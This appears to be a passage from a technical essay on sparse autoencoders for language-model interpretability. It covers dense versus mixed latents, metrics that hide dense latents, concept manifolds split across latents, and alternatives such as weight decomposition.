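Some dense latents may instead be mixtures of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show how mixtures arise when L0 is too low. They built artificial data from five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of samples, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the co-occurring feature. When that feature instead tended to be absent while the others were active, the component was negative.

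A simple case shows why. Suppose features A and B have strength 1 when active, but the autoencoder has no room for a latent for B. Its bias supplies p, the overall frequency of B. When A is active, B is present with probability q. If the latent for A also adds an amount c in the direction of B, the squared error from B is on average

q(1 − p − c)² + (1 − q)(p + c)²

The reconstruction error is smallest when c = q − p. The latent for A therefore gains a positive component of B if the two tend to occur together, and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. In either case, a latent that represented only A would give a worse reconstruction.

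A larger experiment used 50 features, with about eleven active at once. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the dictionary of true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

No true L0 is known for real models, but an L0 of about 200 worked best for detecting labelled concepts from a few latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Below an L0 of about 200, the decoder columns became more similar to one another, as they do when latents mix features. If many public autoencoders are too sparse, dense latents make the problem worse because they account for ten or more of the few latents that can be active at once.

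However, these experiments do not show that dense latents consist of sparse features. About four-fifths of the 50 artificial features were themselves active on more than 10% of samples, and the latents for the frequent features were the worst affected. These results fit an autoencoder distorting real dense features at least as well as they fit one merging sparse features.

Other evidence counts against mixing as a general explanation for dense latents. They almost disappeared in the sparsest of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU autoencoders, where they should be most common if a low L0 created them by merging sparse features, although a stronger sparsity penalty would also make latents for real dense variables less active. The confidence direction in Gemma is harder to explain as mixing, because an accidental sum of unrelated features would be unlikely to regulate entropy through normalisation.

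The three explanations can each be right about different latents. Confidence is the clearest example of a real dense variable, and many of the unexplained latents in the middle layers could be mixtures.

### Averages that hide dense latents

A plain average of interpretability scores can hide low scores among dense latents. As a rough example, suppose 105 dense latents score 0 on an interpretability test and the other 16,279 score 0.8. The plain average is 0.795. With an L0 of 100, an average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.72 if the dense latents are active on 10% of tokens, and 0.55 if they are active on 30%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested the penalty on frequency, recommend reporting both averages.

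The usual measure of reconstruction has a similar weakness. Let w be the first principal component's share of the variance. The fraction of variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained is

U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U_rest

where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along that component and U_rest the unexplained fraction everywhere else. If w is close to 1, U_rest hardly affects the total. Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

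In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the first component is typically about twice the reported fraction. The two are almost equal in OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, which normalise each activation first.

In a more practical test, Smith and colleagues examined whether a few latents could detect harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks absent from the training examples. A linear probe, which can use every dimension of the residual stream, was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse. Around 20 latents could fit the training data but generalised less well than the linear probe. A linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction also had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data, so the reconstruction was missing some relevant information.

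The experiment doesn't show that harmful intent is a dense feature. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be a combination of many concepts, or that the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant ones. They conclude that current autoencoders are far from finding a canonical set of the model's concepts, and are unsure whether such a set exists.

### A curve split among many latents

Position adds a further problem, because inspecting latents one at a time hides its shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of representing a curve. An autoencoder captures the curve if a small fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, reconstructs every point. It tiles the curve if different latents cover different stretches.

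Optimizing for sparsity can favour tiling a curve with latents that each cover a short stretch of it. Claude represents character count on a six-dimensional curve. Describing a point on that curve with a fixed set of axes could take up to six active latents, while the ten local latents need only about two. If a hundred latents covered overlapping stretches of the curve, two would still be active at a time, but each would be active on only about 2% of wrapped text, so none would count as dense.

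Bhalla and colleagues first tested artificial data with 48 known shapes, including helices, embedded in 128 dimensions. TopK autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. When fewer latents were active, unrelated groups of them each captured parts of a shape, and when more were active, many were redundant at each point.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. No small group of latents captured the curve for any of these concepts. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupied. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

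The autoencoder can therefore preserve a curve that is invisible in any single latent. To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents were active at the same time. They recorded each latent's state as s_i = 1 if active and −1 if not, and fitted the model

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

Here h_i accounts for how often latent i is active, and J_ij for any direct tendency of latents i and j to be active together or to exclude each other. A strongly positive or negative J_ij suggests that the two latents belong to the same structure. Using J_ij grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature correctly, whereas comparing the directions of their decoder columns did not. Using J_ij also revealed a structure for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

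The method may work less well for dense variables. A latent that is active almost everywhere gets a large h and weak ties to other latents, so the procedure could leave it out of the group it belongs to. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

### Other units of analysis

Sun and colleagues call for methods that can find features that are not sparse. One proposal is to treat a whole subspace as a feature. Bhalla and colleagues build on work by Engels and colleagues, who described the circle that language models form for the days of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues provide evidence that such shapes matter for a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared distances between the model's internal representations of ages with distances between the corresponding output distributions, measured along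 the curve that those distributions form. The correlation was 0.999 when they measured the internal distances along the internal curve and 0.36 when they measured them in a straight line.

A single multi-dimensional feature could represent the whole position helix, but it wouldn't be sparse. The circle for weekdays is irrelevant to most text, while GPT-2 uses its helix on every token. A dictionary of subspaces would still need some way to represent the helix without incurring a sparsity penalty on every token.

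Another proposal is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Training also searches for the most harmful way to remove the supposedly unnecessary parts, and requires the output to stay nearly the same under that removal. This makes it harder for a decomposition to look sparse by leaving out something the model uses.

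Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. At a given level of sparsity, it reproduced the model's behavior better than transcoders did. The parts it found were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and less often split one feature among several parts. They also used these parts to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

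Because the value v_c · x can be positive or negative, the method can use a single part to read a dense variable that an autoencoder would split between two antipodal latents. But Bushnaq and colleagues still assume sparsity in mechanisms, if not in features. They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and their training penalises parts that it does use on every input. The results also come from a model smaller than the smallest GPT-2, so they don't show whether the method would find the dense mechanisms of a model like Gemma.

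Another approach sorts directions by their relation to the next prediction, without assuming sparsity. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started with the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the predicted token, then added the directions along which the remaining vectors varied most between prompts. On prompts with one-word answers, the region spanned by these directions had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of model width.

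Disturbing the directions that varied most changed the output immediately, and disturbing the next most variable group changed it several tokens later. The thousands of remaining directions had little direct influence on the next token, but the models still needed them to generate text. A dictionary judged only by its effect on the next token could therefore miss dense features that affect later tokens.

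The region is small partly because the method limits the group of most variable directions to twelve and chooses the next group by the same procedure. The starting direction also changes with the predicted token, so the region is not the same subspace for every prediction. Guda measured variation between prompts, not how often a feature is active, so a direction far from the prediction could carry a dense variable, many sparse features or both.
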